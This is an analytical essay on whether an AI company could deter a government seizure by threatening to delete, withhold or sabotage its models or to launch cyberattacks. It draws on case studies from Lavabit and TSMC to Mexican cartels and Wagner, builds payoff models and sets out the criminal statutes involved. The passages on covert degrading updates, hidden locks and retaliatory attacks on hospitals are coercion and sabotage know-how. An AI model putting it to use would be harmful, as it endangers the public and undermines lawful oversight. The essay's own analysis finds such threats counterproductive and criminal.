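The appeals court upheld the contempt ruling against Levison in April 2014 because he had not raised his main legal arguments in the lower court. As Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Upholds Contempt Against Lavabit* explains, the court did not decide whether the government may force a company to give up its master keys. Judge Agee's opinion mentions Lavabit's closure only in a footnote. The penalties were for disobeying court orders, not for closing the company.

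Lavabit shows that an owner can sometimes destroy what the state wants after complying with an order to hand it over. It is not a case of deterrence, though. The opinion records no earlier threat to close, and if Levison had made one, prosecutors might have asked the judge to forbid it. Unlike an AI firm, Levison was the sole owner and had no board or shareholders to persuade. Closing the service also stopped the traffic, whereas a government with a copy of an AI model could keep running it after the company closed.

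### Taiwan's chip factories

The best-known proposal to deter a seizure by threatening to destroy what the attacker wants is *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021), which suggested that Taiwan threaten to destroy the factories of TSMC, the world's most important chipmaker, if China invaded. McKinney and Harris doubt that the United States could still stop an invasion, so they want to make Taiwan "unwantable". They recall that Mao Zedong told Henry Kissinger in 1975 that he would not take the island back yet because it was full of counterrevolutionaries.

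China wants Taiwan mainly for reasons unrelated to chips, so destroying the factories would remove only part of what it wants. The proposal relies more on China's dependence as a customer. In 2020, Chinese factories made only 6% of the chips that China used, and TSMC was its most important supplier. If China invaded, it would lose that supply while it was fighting a war. This loss is B in the calculation, and it is why the threat might work on a government that badly wants the island.

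McKinney and Harris acknowledge that China might not believe the threat. They suggest an automatic mechanism that would destroy the factories once an invasion was confirmed, along with plans to evacuate the engineers. They cite the precedent of Sweden, which threatened to wreck its own iron mines if Nazi Germany invaded. A false alarm would destroy Taiwan's most valuable asset. An AI firm that set its weights to delete automatically would run the same risk, and the takeover of a company is harder to recognize than an invasion.

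They also argue that Taiwan and the United States have to make peace more tolerable for China. They think writers on deterrence neglect what a state loses by holding back. To reduce that loss for China, they want Washington to say plainly that it has no plans to support Taiwanese independence. An AI firm could do something similar by guarding its weights better against foreign spies, letting officials inspect its work and agreeing to supply the state on dependable terms. In the running example, reducing Y from 30 to 0 turns a threat that can't work into one that works only if d is above 0.80. Reducing Y would also give the state less reason to consider a seizure.

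Critics object that the plan would hurt Taiwan more than China. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* points out that Taiwan's own missiles need advanced chips, so blowing up the factories would weaken the island's defense in the middle of a war. It proposes a chip embargo on China instead, which would cut off China's supply and leave the factories standing. Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, said in 2022 that there was no need to destroy TSMC because it could not make advanced chips without foreign equipment and parts.

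In May 2024, TechCentral carried a Bloomberg report that ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, could disable them remotely if China invaded Taiwan. The report relied on unnamed sources, and ASML and TSMC declined to comment. The machines need such frequent maintenance that they soon stop working without ASML's spare parts, so ASML could probably also disable them by withholding parts and maintenance. TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, had already told CNN that an invasion would leave the company's factories "non-operable".

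ASML's threat is easier to believe than one that Taiwan would have to carry out, because ASML's managers would be in the Netherlands, far from the invading army, and would not be destroying their own country's main industry. An American AI firm has no comparable position against the American government. The nearest equivalent might be a foreign supplier refusing to service the firm's computers after a seizure, but that would be the supplier's decision.

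### Refusing to supply

ASML could stop servicing the machines and let them fail, or it could switch them off. Stopping service is withholding, because TSMC, which owns the machines, loses only ASML's future help. Switching them off damages something TSMC has paid for, even if ASML could later repair it.

Withholding is usually legal, and it has other advantages for a firm. The firm can start small, by delaying one contract, and can resume supply when the dispute ends. That makes its assurances more convincing, because officials can see what they would get back by compromising, whereas a firm that has deleted its only model cannot offer to restore it.

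Withholding works best before a seizure, because once the state has taken over, its own managers decide whom the firm supplies. The main thing they cannot control is whether the staff are willing to work. A staff threat to leave can be powerful. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman was back within five days.

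That threat was directed at a few directors, and Microsoft had offered the employees jobs. A government could press other firms not to hire them, and it might care less than a board would about the company's value. But it could not lawfully force the employees to keep working. If most of a lab's researchers pledged in advance to resign if the state seized it, officials would probably take that more seriously than a threat by the chief executive to delete the weights. Mass resignation would hurt the state, break no law and need no secret preparation.

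### Musk and the Dragon spacecraft

Elon Musk made the best-known recent threat to withhold something from the American government, and it lasted a few hours. On June 5, 2025, during a public quarrel, President Donald Trump suggested canceling the government contracts of Musk's companies. Musk replied on X that his rocket company, SpaceX, would immediately begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft.

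Dragon was then the only American spacecraft regularly carrying astronauts to the International Space Station. Boeing's alternative, Starliner, had developed technical problems on its first crewed flight the year before. If SpaceX had retired Dragon, NASA would have had to rely on Russia to take its astronauts there. That evening, a stranger on X advised both men to cool off for a couple of days. Musk called this good advice and said SpaceX would not decommission Dragon.

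Administration officials looked for SpaceX contracts to cancel, but *The Wall Street Journal* reported in July that they had concluded most were vital to the Defense Department and NASA. SpaceX therefore had leverage, but Musk's threat probably didn't create it, because officials would have found the same dependence if he had said nothing.

The threat also gave NASA and the Pentagon a reason to depend less on SpaceX. *The Washington Post* reported that officials at both urged SpaceX's competitors to develop alternatives more quickly. Within hours of the threat, Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist and a prominent ally, called on him to seize SpaceX under the Defense Production Act, but Trump did not do so.

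An AI firm would probably have less leverage of this kind than SpaceX. Developing and certifying a spacecraft for astronauts takes years, but a government that lost one AI model could often switch to a competitor's. The switch would be slower if the armed forces had built their systems around one model, or if one firm was far ahead of the rest.

### Nexperia

In 2025, the Dutch government took control of the chipmaker Nexperia, and a halt in supplies followed. Nexperia is a Dutch company, owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, that makes simple chips for cars and other products. On September 30, the Dutch economy minister intervened under a law the government had not invoked since 1952. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025), the order let the minister block or reverse decisions that might harm the company or Europe's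 chip supply. Officials said the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, had improperly moved money and technology abroad.

American pressure may also have contributed. US officials had warned in June that Nexperia could lose access to the American market if Zhang stayed, according to court papers described in DutchNews' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025). In October, an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang as a director and put nearly all of Wingtech's voting rights under an independent administrator. Members of Nexperia's board had brought that case, and the Dutch government says it was not involved.

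China's commerce ministry responded on October 4 by blocking Nexperia from exporting chips from China, as The Standard's *Nexperia suspends supplies of wafers to Chinese assembly plant letter shows* reports. The block mattered because Nexperia made its silicon wafers in Europe but sent most of them to China for finishing. S&P Global puts China's share of the company's capacity for finished products at about 80%. Volvo and Volkswagen warned that they might have to close factories. The Chinese government also told Nexperia's employees in China to ignore orders from the Dutch headquarters, according to *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination* (Tan, 2026).

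In late October, headquarters in turn stopped sending wafers to its largest Chinese plant, in Dongguan. Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025) says that the Chinese units had refused to pay for the wafers, opened unauthorized bank accounts and told customers to send money there.

A trade truce between the United States and China eased the crisis. On November 1, China announced that it would exempt some Nexperia chips from the export ban. On November 19, the Dutch minister suspended the order. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) describes the suspension as a constructive step in response to Chinese goodwill.

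The Dutch government seems to have retreated because chips were withheld, but most of the leverage was China's. The Chinese government imposed the export ban and was also bargaining with Washington over tariffs and rare earths. Wingtech's part was that it owned a plant that carmakers could not quickly replace, in a place where Dutch officials had no power. Even without a ban, the plant's managers might have refused to ship chips, but they could hardly have held out for long if the Chinese government had sided with the Dutch.

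The company's owner also gained much less from the retreat than China did. The minister suspended his order, but the court's measures stayed in force, so Wingtech did not get Nexperia back. A year later, the company was still split in two. On November 11, 2026, the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's business, under threat of fines of up to €300 million, as Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports. The court also let its appointed officials look for outside investors. Wingtech says these officials want it to keep the Chinese companies and accept a minority stake in the rest. The officials say they have not decided to reduce Wingtech's ownership and are not trying to expropriate it.

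Wingtech plans to appeal and has sued in China, where a court has frozen about 2.1 billion yuan ($315 million) of assets belonging to Nexperia and a sister company. Nexperia is seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). The dispute has also reduced Wingtech's revenue, which fell by 93% in the first nine months of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*.

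Meanwhile, each half of Nexperia was finding ways to operate without the other. The Chinese half found local wafer suppliers and began small-scale production using their wafers in July and August, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. The Dutch half is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. It has also gained customers who want a supply that doesn't depend on China, its interim chief executive says in TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026). He thinks the halves could still reunite. But withholding supplies lost much of its force within about a year, and the same may have begun to happen with Dragon once NASA started looking for alternatives.

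An American AI firm could get leverage like Wingtech's only if it kept something essential, such as its newest weights and part of its staff, in another country whose government was willing to protect it. That government would then decide when to use the leverage and what to accept in return, and it might settle for terms that did not help the firm. Washington would also have a new reason to seize the firm before it had moved them abroad.

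### When refusing becomes sabotage

Some ways of withholding a model come close to destroying it. Suppose a government runs an AI model on its own computers, and the firm stops sending updates during a dispute. The model still works but gradually becomes outdated. This is still withholding, even if it badly inconveniences the government.

Suppose the firm sends an update that makes the model stop working. This is destruction, even if the firm can undo it later, because the government loses something it already had. An update that secretly made the model give worse answers would be just as destructive, and probably more dangerous, because users would go on trusting the model.

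A license that expires is harder to classify. If the contract says the model will stop working on a certain date unless both sides renew, the government gets the period of use it paid for. If the firm hides the expiry date in the software, the government has good reason to think it is buying permanent use. Whether the firm discloses the date therefore matters as much as the mechanism. A firm that wanted the expiry to deter seizure would have to disclose it anyway.

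The theft of Ukrainian farm machinery is a real example of a hidden lock. In 2022, Russian troops took nearly $5 million worth of equipment from a John Deere dealer in the occupied city of Melitopol. CNN reported that some of it traveled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the thieves found that someone had locked it remotely. Few people would call this sabotage, since the dealer still owned the machines. But the lock did not prevent the theft, presumably because the thieves did not expect it.

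A lawful refusal can also look like an attack because of its effect on other people. A firm that switches off its service to a hospital without notice has damaged no property, but patients may suffer as much as they would from a cyberattack. Giving several months' notice would avoid most of this harm, but it would also give officials time to find another supplier.

A cautious firm could include its right to stop supply in the contract, give notice before using that right, and not interfere with any copy the customer had paid to keep. Officials might still not trust the firm, because a company that can update a model can also disable it. That possibility worried the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic, and no contract can remove the ability while the updates continue.

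## What happened when other private groups threatened states

Drug traffickers and mercenaries have used violence to force governments to make concessions, and some succeeded for a while. These groups differ from an AI firm in many ways, but their cases show how governments respond when a private group on their territory carries out a threat of disruption.

### Culiacán

On October 17, 2019, a Mexican force of about 350 detained Ovidio Guzmán López at a house in Culiacán, Sinaloa. He was a son of Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, the former leader of the Sinaloa Cartel, and the United States wanted to try him for drug trafficking. Within hours, 700 to 800 gunmen came out to free him. They blocked roads with burning vehicles, took soldiers hostage and attacked a housing complex where soldiers' families lived. At least eight people died. The government released Guzmán the same day, and President Andrés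 Manuel López Obrador said that capturing one criminal was not worth people's lives.

Within a few hours, the cartel made a state undo something it had already done, which Schelling thought was usually harder than deterring the state from doing it. The violence kept getting worse, and the gunmen could stop it as soon as Guzmán was free. Their demand was also easy to meet in full, because the government kept nothing of value when it released him. A state that gave back an AI firm, however, could keep a copy of the model.

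The government then spent about five months preparing to try again. On January 5, 2023, it sent more than 3,500 troops to Sinaloa, captured Guzmán in a village outside Culiacán and flew him to Mexico City that day. Gunmen again burned vehicles and blocked roads, and they fired on planes at Culiacán's airport. Ten soldiers, a police officer and 19 cartel members died, but the government kept Guzmán in custody and extradited him to the United States that September.

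The cartel fought at least as hard as it had in 2019, but its violence could no longer achieve anything, because holding Culiacán would not bring Guzmán back from Mexico City. He had gained 39 months of freedom, though it is hard to tell how much of that he owed to the government's fear of another battle. López Obrador was generally reluctant to confront the cartels, and many observers suspected American pressure behind the second operation because it came three days before President Joe Biden arrived for a summit.

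In a third confrontation, on February 22, 2026, Mexican forces killed Nemesio "El Mencho" Oseguera Cervantes, the leader of the Jalisco New Generation Cartel, during an operation in the state of Jalisco. His followers burned vehicles and blocked roads in several states until the next day. The fighting killed 25 members of the National Guard and about 32 cartel members.

The gunmen retaliated even though it could not bring Oseguera back. Backward induction would suggest they had no reason to, but a cartel usually survives the loss of its leader, and the next leader is safer if officials remember the retaliation. Mexican officials must have expected violence after two battles over Guzmán, yet they still went after Oseguera, so a believable threat was not enough to deter them.

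### The Extraditables

In the 1980s, Pablo Escobar and other Colombian traffickers formed a group called the Extraditables to stop their government from sending them to the United States for trial. They said they would rather die at home than sit in an American prison.

In August 1989, gunmen working for the traffickers murdered Luis Carlos Galán, the favorite in the next presidential election. President Virgilio Barco revived extradition by decree, and the Extraditables declared war on the government. In November, a bomb destroyed an Avianca airliner and killed all 107 people on board. Nine days later, a truck bomb outside the security service's headquarters in Bogotá killed more than 60 people, but Barco continued to extradite traffickers.

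César Gaviria, who became president in August 1990, offered shorter sentences and protection from extradition to traffickers who surrendered and confessed. Meanwhile, Escobar's men kidnapped prominent journalists to pressure the government. Three Ochoa brothers, Escobar's partners in the Medellín cartel, had surrendered by February 1991, but Escobar wanted a firmer guarantee. On June 19, an assembly writing a new constitution voted 51 to 13 to ban the extradition of native-born Colombians, and Escobar surrendered within hours.

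Few private groups have ever won as much from a state by force as the traffickers did when Colombia banned extradition, but violence was only part of the reason for the ban. Many Colombians already saw extradition as an insult to their country's sovereignty, and the traffickers reportedly bribed members of the assembly. The government could also still try traffickers at home, so it gave up less than it might seem.

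Escobar moved into a comfortable prison that he largely controlled, where he kept running his business and had associates murdered. When the government tried to transfer him in July 1992, he escaped. The police hunted him with American help, while a vigilante group backed by his rivals attacked his property and his associates. Police shot him dead in Medellín on December 2, 1993. Four years later, Colombia's Congress restored extradition for future crimes.

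The Ochoa brothers did much better. They stopped fighting once they had a deal and were free again in 1996, after about five years in prison. The government kept its word to traffickers who gave up violence, at least for the crimes they had already committed.

### The Wagner mutiny

The Wagner Group, a private military company led by Yevgeny Prigozhin, fought for Russia in Ukraine with tens of thousands of men. In June 2023, the Russian defense ministry ordered volunteer units to sign contracts with the ministry by July 1. This would have ended Wagner's independence, so the dispute resembles the seizure of a firm more than the drug cases do.

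Prigozhin refused. On June 23 he accused the ministry of shelling a Wagner camp and began a mutiny, demanding the removal of the defense minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov. Between 8,000 and 25,000 fighters took part. They occupied a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, sent a column toward Moscow and shot down several aircraft. Estimates of the number of Russian servicemen killed range from 13 to 29.

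President Vladimir Putin called the mutiny treason, but within about a day his government made a deal through the president of Belarus. Prigozhin would turn back and move to Belarus, and the authorities would drop the charges against him. Shoigu and Gerasimov kept their jobs. On August 23, Prigozhin's plane broke up in the air, killing him and the nine others on board, including Wagner's military commander, Dmitry Utkin. Western officials suspected an assassination, which the Kremlin denied. The defense ministry took over much of Wagner's work in Africa.

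Prigozhin gave up his leverage when his column turned around, and after that he had only the government's promise. Any private group that stops fighting has the same problem. An AI firm in a country with independent courts would be better placed because it could ask a judge to enforce a settlement. But the judge might refuse if officials had signed it under threat of a cyberattack.

| Case | What the state gave | What followed |
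|---|---|---|
| Culiacán, 2019 | Guzmán's release | Recapture after 39 months |
| Colombia, 1991 | A ban on extradition | Escobar's death after 29 months; extradition again after six and a half years |
| Wagner, 2023 | Dropped charges | Prigozhin's death after 60 days |

None of the governments that gave way treated the concession as permanent. Mexico and Russia gave way within a day because the violence had caught them unprepared, and Mexico used the time it gained to plan a better operation. The Dutch government retreated only partly over Nexperia, and Costa Rica never gave way to Conti.

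Still, a delay can be worth having. An AI firm could develop several generations of models or move some of its work abroad in 39 months, though it could do very little in 60 days.

### How often terrorism succeeds

These cases are famous partly because governments gave way, so they may make threats look more effective than they usually are. Abrahms (2006) examined all 28 groups that the US State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organizations since 2001, and compared their 42 stated policy aims with what they achieved. Abrahms counted partial successes as successes and credited terrorism even where something else, such as a peace process, might have helped. The groups still achieved only 3 of the 42 aims, or 7%. Economic sanctions, which many scholars consider weak, succeeded 34% of the time in the leading study of them.

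Groups that wanted territory achieved 3 of their 8 aims, while those that wanted to transform or destroy a society achieved none of 22. But Abrahms thinks the choice of target mattered more. Groups that mainly attacked civilians never got what they wanted, even when their aims were limited. He argues that people infer a group's goals from the effects of its attacks. If a group kills civilians, they conclude that it wants to destroy their society, whatever it demands, and they see no point in compromise.

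If Abrahms is right, a firm that shut down hospitals to protect its independence would struggle to convince anyone that it wanted only independence. It might do better by attacking only government systems, though the successful groups in the study fought soldiers, which is very different from disabling computers.

The list leaves out some possible successes. It includes only groups still active in 2001, so any that had won and disbanded earlier are missing. Abrahms also excluded campaigns to obtain prisoners or money, so a case like Guzmán's release would not count. But one of the three successes was temporary. The Tamil Tigers controlled part of Sri Lanka from 1990, but the army destroyed them in 2009. The review *The effectiveness of terrorism* reports that Abrahms reached the same conclusion about targets in 2012, after allowing for each side's strength and the size of the group's demands,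 and that Page Fortna's 2015 study agreed.

Critics think Abrahms defines success too narrowly. Thomas (2014), in *Rewarding Bad Behavior*, followed 106 African rebel groups month by month from 1989 to 2010 and counted formal talks with the government as a gain. In Thomas's statistical model, the chance of talks is about 30% after a month with no terrorist attacks and about 88% after a month with 20. Groups that carried out more attacks also received more concessions.

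The groups averaged 0.36 attacks a month, so few came anywhere near 20. They were also fighting civil wars, so their governments could not simply arrest them. Talks would also be a poor reward for an AI firm, which could probably get them without attacking anyone.

*Terrorism Works, for Its Supporters* (Coe, Schram and Yoo, 2024) argues that terrorism can win concessions for a group's supporters even when the terrorists don't get what they want. Terrorists rely on these supporters for money, shelter and recruits. The supporters often want much less than the terrorists do, so a government can satisfy them with a modest concession. Once they stop helping, the terrorists are easier to defeat. Coe and colleagues find this pattern in the campaigns of Hamas and the Provisional IRA, where governments sometimes made concessions that satisfied the supporters but not the fighters, and violence then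 fell.

An AI firm's managers depend on investors and staff in much the same way. A government could offer the investors a fair price and the staff secure jobs, and it would probably lose less by doing so than by giving up the seizure.

### Why governments worry about precedent

A government that gives way to one group may encourage others to threaten it. *The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974) studies this problem using the example of a chain with stores in 20 towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing store. The chain earns 5 in a town without a rival, 2 if it shares the market and 0 if it fights a price war. Fighting the first few rivals to frighten off the rest seems sensible. If the chain fought three and the other 17 stayed away, it would earn 85, compared with 40 if it shared the market in every town.

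Backward induction leads to the opposite conclusion. In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it will share the market. The last rival knows this, so a price war in the 19th town would not deter it, and the chain will share that market too. *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a chapter in a textbook by Eric Rasmusen, explains that the same reasoning applies in every town back to the first. Selten called this a "disturbing disagreement" between the theory and how people would plausibly behave.

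In 1982, the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed that a little uncertainty can make it sensible for a chain store to fight new rivals. If rivals suspect that the chain might enjoy price wars, it can strengthen that suspicion by fighting early. Governments are in a similar position, because challengers can't be sure how tough they are. Governments also never know which challenger will be the last, so they can't reason backward from that one.

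The risk of setting a precedent makes an AI firm's threat less likely to deter a government. Suppose the government expects that holding back after a public threat would lead other groups to make threats that cause it a total loss of 40. This raises Y, its loss from restraint, from 30 to 70. In the running example, the threat would then deter officials only if they put the chance of successful retaliation above 0.50, up from 0.37.

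There is some evidence that governments refuse one group's demands to deter others. Walter (2006), in *Building Reputation*, studied separatist movements between 1956 and 2002. Governments were much less likely to accommodate a movement if their country had many ethnic groups that might make similar demands, or if the land that might come into dispute was valuable. Governments that refused the first challenger were less likely to face a second or third. Walter's later book, *Reputation and Civil War*, argues that Indonesia fought in East Timor and Aceh mainly to show its other minorities that they would suffer if they tried to secede. Even so, East Timor became independent in 2002, and Aceh got broad autonomy a few years later.

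Sambanis, Germann and Schädel (2018) dispute the statistics in *SDM*. They identified 464 self-determination movements since 1945, whereas Walter's main analysis covered 86 and overrepresented violent ones. They also found errors in how Walter had recorded governments' responses. Among the 51 movements in both datasets, Walter recorded no accommodation in 59%, while they found none in only 4%. When they reran Walter's analysis with corrected responses, the link between the number of ethnic groups and a government's refusal to compromise was no longer statistically significant.

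*Reputation, Concessions, and Territorial Civil War*, by Bormann and Savun, may explain part of the disagreement. Using data on 120 states between 1946 and 2013, they found that territorial concessions led to rebellions by other groups only if the government had made them after fighting rather than in peacetime. The groups that rebelled had neither autonomy nor a share in the central government. A concession after a war shows such groups that they can gain concessions by fighting.

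Ethnic minorities and technology companies have little in common, so these results may not carry over. Giving in to an AI firm could still set an important precedent, even though there are only a few frontier firms, because criminals and foreign governments could learn that the state gives in to cyber threats. If Bormann and Savun's finding applies to companies, a firm has a better chance of getting what it wants through ordinary bargaining than through threats, because the government can compromise without showing others that threats work.

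When a group tries to break away, a state's main concern may be foreign rivals rather than its reputation. *An External Security Theory of Secessionist Conflict*, a chapter by the political scientist Ahsan Butt, argues that the more a state believes separatists threaten its security against outside powers, the more violently it responds. By this reasoning, a government would be least willing to leave an AI firm alone if it feared that a foreign rival would gain from the firm's independence, even if no other company was likely to seek independence too.

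### When a crackdown provokes retaliation

A state can also influence whether a group retaliates. In *The Logic of Violence in Drug War*, Lessing asks why crackdowns make some cartels fight and others keep quiet. Cartels mostly want officials to leave them alone and seldom want to overthrow the state, so they offer officials bribes and threaten those who refuse. A harsher crackdown lets officials demand larger bribes, which makes violence more attractive to the cartel. Lessing's model predicts that cartels will fight back if corruption is widespread and the state treats them much the same whether or not they are violent.

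Mexico and Brazil seem to fit this prediction. Over six years, crackdowns increased violence between cartels and the state ninefold in Mexico but reduced it by two-thirds in Brazil, according to *The Logic of Violence in Drug Wars*, a summary of Lessing's research. Mexico attacked its cartels "without distinctions", so a cartel gained nothing by being peaceful. Brazil moved to what Lessing calls conditional repression. This means concentrating force on the more violent groups so that the others have a reason to hold back, according to the news site InSight Crime's account of his later book. The mechanism is plausible, but two countries can't prove the theory, since they differ in many other ways.

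A government could easily apply conditional repression to an AI firm. It could pay the owners and keep the managers who cooperated, while prosecuting anyone who retaliated. If it instead announced that it would confiscate the company without payment and jail its executives whatever they did, it would repeat Mexico's mistake, because the executives would have much less to lose by retaliating.

### How far an AI firm resembles these groups

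The gunmen in Culiacán in 2019 outnumbered the force sent to capture Guzmán by about two to one. An AI firm has no gunmen and controls no territory. Officials know the addresses of its offices and data centers, and its staff would probably let them in. Wagner had an army, but its old leadership lasted only two months after the group's mutiny.

Guzmán and Escobar also had little to lose legally, because both already faced long prison sentences in the United States. AI executives have lawful fortunes that a court could freeze and reputations that would help them find other work. Officials would know that these executives had far more to lose by retaliating.

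An AI firm has one advantage over these groups, since it might do more harm. The Sinaloa Cartel paralyzed one city, but a large cyberattack could disrupt a whole country, and soldiers could not fight it in the streets. If governments give in mainly because of how much damage they face, an AI firm might succeed where better-armed groups failed.

But the amount of damage doesn't explain the Mexican cases very well. The cartel got Guzmán back in 2019 after a battle that killed far fewer people than the battles of 2023 and 2026, which won the cartels nothing. It succeeded because the government was unprepared and could end the violence immediately by letting one man go. A firm might surprise the government in the same way, but giving the company back might not bring quick relief. Even if the firm called off its attack in minutes, hospitals and banks might take weeks to restore their systems.

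Colombia is the better precedent for a firm that hopes to win by causing a great deal of harm. But the traffickers kept up their campaign for almost two years while hiding from the police and replacing men who were arrested or killed. An AI firm could hardly sustain such a campaign after the state had seized its computers.

### Threats that leave no record

In all these cases, the public knows about the threat because the group carried it out. Threats that worked without an attack are missing, as they are from the count of cyber operations between rival states. In Coe and colleagues' basic model, threats always work without an attack, because the government knows exactly what would provoke one and changes its policy just enough to prevent it. Attacks occur only when the researchers add uncertainty to the model.

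This can distort the statistics badly. Suppose 100 groups threaten their governments, and 60 of the governments drop their plans without saying why. The other 40 go ahead and suffer attacks, and 3 of them then give in. A researcher who could count only the attacks would find a success rate of 7.5%, although the threats had worked in 63 of the 100 cases.

Nobody knows how often such threats deter states, and a government that leaves a dangerous group alone may have reasons other than fear of retaliation. Ismael "El Mayo" Zambada, a founder of the Sinaloa Cartel, avoided prison for decades. Fear of a battle like the one in Culiacán may have protected him, but he was also good at hiding and later admitted to bribing police, soldiers and politicians. American authorities arrested him in July 2024, after one of El Chapo's sons abducted him and flew him across the border.

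Zambada's arrest set off a war between factions of the cartel that has left more than 4,000 people dead or missing. Officials who foresaw the war might have left him alone to avoid it, even if nobody had threatened it, so it belongs in C, the harm from a seizure without any threat.

The same uncertainty applies to AI firms. If officials had dropped a plan to take over a company because they feared retaliation, both sides would have reason to keep it secret. The government would not want to look weak, and the firm would not want to face prosecution. Officials could also give in to a secret threat more easily than to a public one, because other groups would not learn that it had worked.

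## Whether a threat would turn the firm into an enemy

A government that backs down in secret still has to live with the firm that threatened it, and officials may decide they can't if that firm is able to disrupt the whole country. Because of the threat, the state would then treat the firm as an enemy to disable rather than as an owner or contractor to bargain with, which might lead to the seizure the firm was trying to prevent.

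1. To deter the state, the firm has to convince officials that it can do serious harm and is willing to.
2. Officials who believe this will see the firm as a danger to remove, and no longer as the other side in a dispute to settle.
3. The firm's allies, staff and suppliers will desert it, and judges will be less willing to protect it.
4. So leaving the firm alone will cost the state more, and seizing it will cost less.
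5. So the threat makes a seizure more likely.

A threat that makes the firm more alarming also makes seizing it more dangerous. Either effect could be larger, so the conclusion doesn't follow from the other steps without estimates of both.

### Raising the cost of restraint

In the running example, the cost of restraint, Y, is 30, and the threat deters the state if officials put the chance of successful retaliation, p, above about 0.37. Suppose that hearing the threat convinces them that the firm is an enemy, and Y rises from 30 to 130. Now p has to exceed

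(V + Y − C) / H = (100 + 130 − 20) / 300 = 0.70

If officials think there is a 50% chance of retaliation, seizing the firm is worth −70 to them. That is worse than the −30 they originally expected from holding back, but better than the −130 they now expect from it. The same threat would have deterred a government that still saw the firm as a difficult contractor.

Officials would add 100 to Y if they saw a one in three chance that the firm would launch the same attack even if they left it alone. Fear of setting a precedent, which Walter studied in separatist conflicts, could raise Y further.

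A threat makes seizing the firm worse for the state by pH, but it also makes holding back worse by however much it raises Y. So the firm gains from the threat only if pH is larger than the increase in Y. The table shows the value of p at which a threat starts to help the firm, and the higher value at which it deters the state.

| Y after the threat | Threat helps if p exceeds | Threat deters if p exceeds |
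|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 60 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 90 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| 130 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| 220 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

A threat can even cause a seizure that would not otherwise have happened. Suppose C is 140, perhaps because officials expect most of the researchers to resign. Without a threat, seizing the firm is worth −40 and holding back is worth −30, so the state holds back. The firm then makes a threat that officials only partly believe, with p at 0.20, and this raises Y to 130. Seizing is now worth −100 and holding back is worth −130, so the state seizes the firm.

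### Striking first

If the state sees the firm as an enemy, it also has a reason to act quickly. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling imagines a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and finds an armed burglar. Both may prefer that the burglar simply leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

Officials who heard the threat would worry that the firm might attack before it lost the ability to. Its managers would worry that the police might arrive at any moment, and might prepare the attack so they could launch it quickly. Officials who discovered these preparations could easily mistake them for the start of an attack.

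Surprise also helps the state by making retaliation less likely to succeed. Suppose p is 0.75 if officials first go through the courts, giving the firm time to prepare, but only 0.25 if they arrest the managers and disconnect the computers without warning. A surprise seizure would be legally riskier and less popular, so C rises from 20 to 60.

| What the state does | Payoff if Y is 30 | Payoff if Y is 130 |
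|---|---|---|
| Holds back | −30 | −130 |
| Seizes after warning | −145 | −145 |
| Seizes by surprise | −35 | −35 |

A government will hold back from seizing the firm unless it regards the firm as an enemy, in which case it will carry out by surprise a seizure it would not have dared to attempt slowly. By making the firm look like an enemy, the threat pushes officials to skip the hearings and lawsuits that would give the firm its best chance of staying independent.

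### The crimes involved

A state does not need a new legal theory to treat such a firm as an enemy, because several federal statutes already apply.

The federal computer extortion law, Section 1030(a)(7) of Title 18 of the United States Code, applies to anyone who, "with intent to extort from any person any money or other thing of value," sends a message across state lines containing a "threat to cause damage to a protected computer." Protected computers include those of the federal government and almost any computer connected to the internet. The statute's definition of a "person" includes a "governmental entity," so the government can be the victim. The maximum sentence for a first offense is five years. Conspiracy is also a crime, so managers could face charges over a threat they planned but never sent.

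The firm's lawyers would have one decent argument, which is that a firm asking only for the government to leave it alone wants no "thing of value". The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument under another statute, the Hobbs Act, in *Sekhar v. United States* (2013). It held that an investor who had threatened a state official's lawyer to get a favorable recommendation had not committed extortion, because the recommendation was not property that the investor could obtain. But "thing of value" is broader than "property", and keeping control of a company worth over a trillion dollars is plainly valuable to its managers.

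A prosecution could also let the government take the firm's assets without paying for them. Section 1030 provides for the forfeiture of personal property that someone used or intended to use to commit the crime. In law, personal property means almost anything except land and buildings, so it could include chips and perhaps model weights. A court might decide that taking a whole frontier model was an excessive fine, which the Eighth Amendment forbids. But the firm would then be disputing whether it deserved any compensation, rather than how much compensation was just.

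Section 2232 makes it a crime to knowingly destroy property "before, during, or after any search for or seizure of property" if the destruction is "for the purpose of preventing or impairing the Government's lawful authority" to take it. The maximum sentence is again five years. Announcing in advance that the firm would delete its weights is not the crime described here, but it would make the purpose easy to prove if the firm then deleted them. The word "lawful" gives the managers some protection. If a president seized the firm without authority, as Truman seized the steel mills, they could argue that there was no lawful authority to impair, but they could go to prison if a court disagreed.

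Section 2332b(g)(5) defines a "Federal crime of terrorism" as an offense that is "calculated to influence or affect the conduct of government by intimidation or coercion," or "to retaliate against government conduct", and that violates one of a long list of statutes. An AI firm's retaliation would almost by definition meet the requirement about motive.

Computer extortion is not on the list, so sending the threat would not be terrorism in this sense, but carrying it out probably would be. The list includes intentional damage to computers if it disrupts medical care, threatens public safety, affects a government computer used for national defense, or affects ten or more protected computers within a year. It also includes damage to government property, which might include the firm's own weights once the government owned them.

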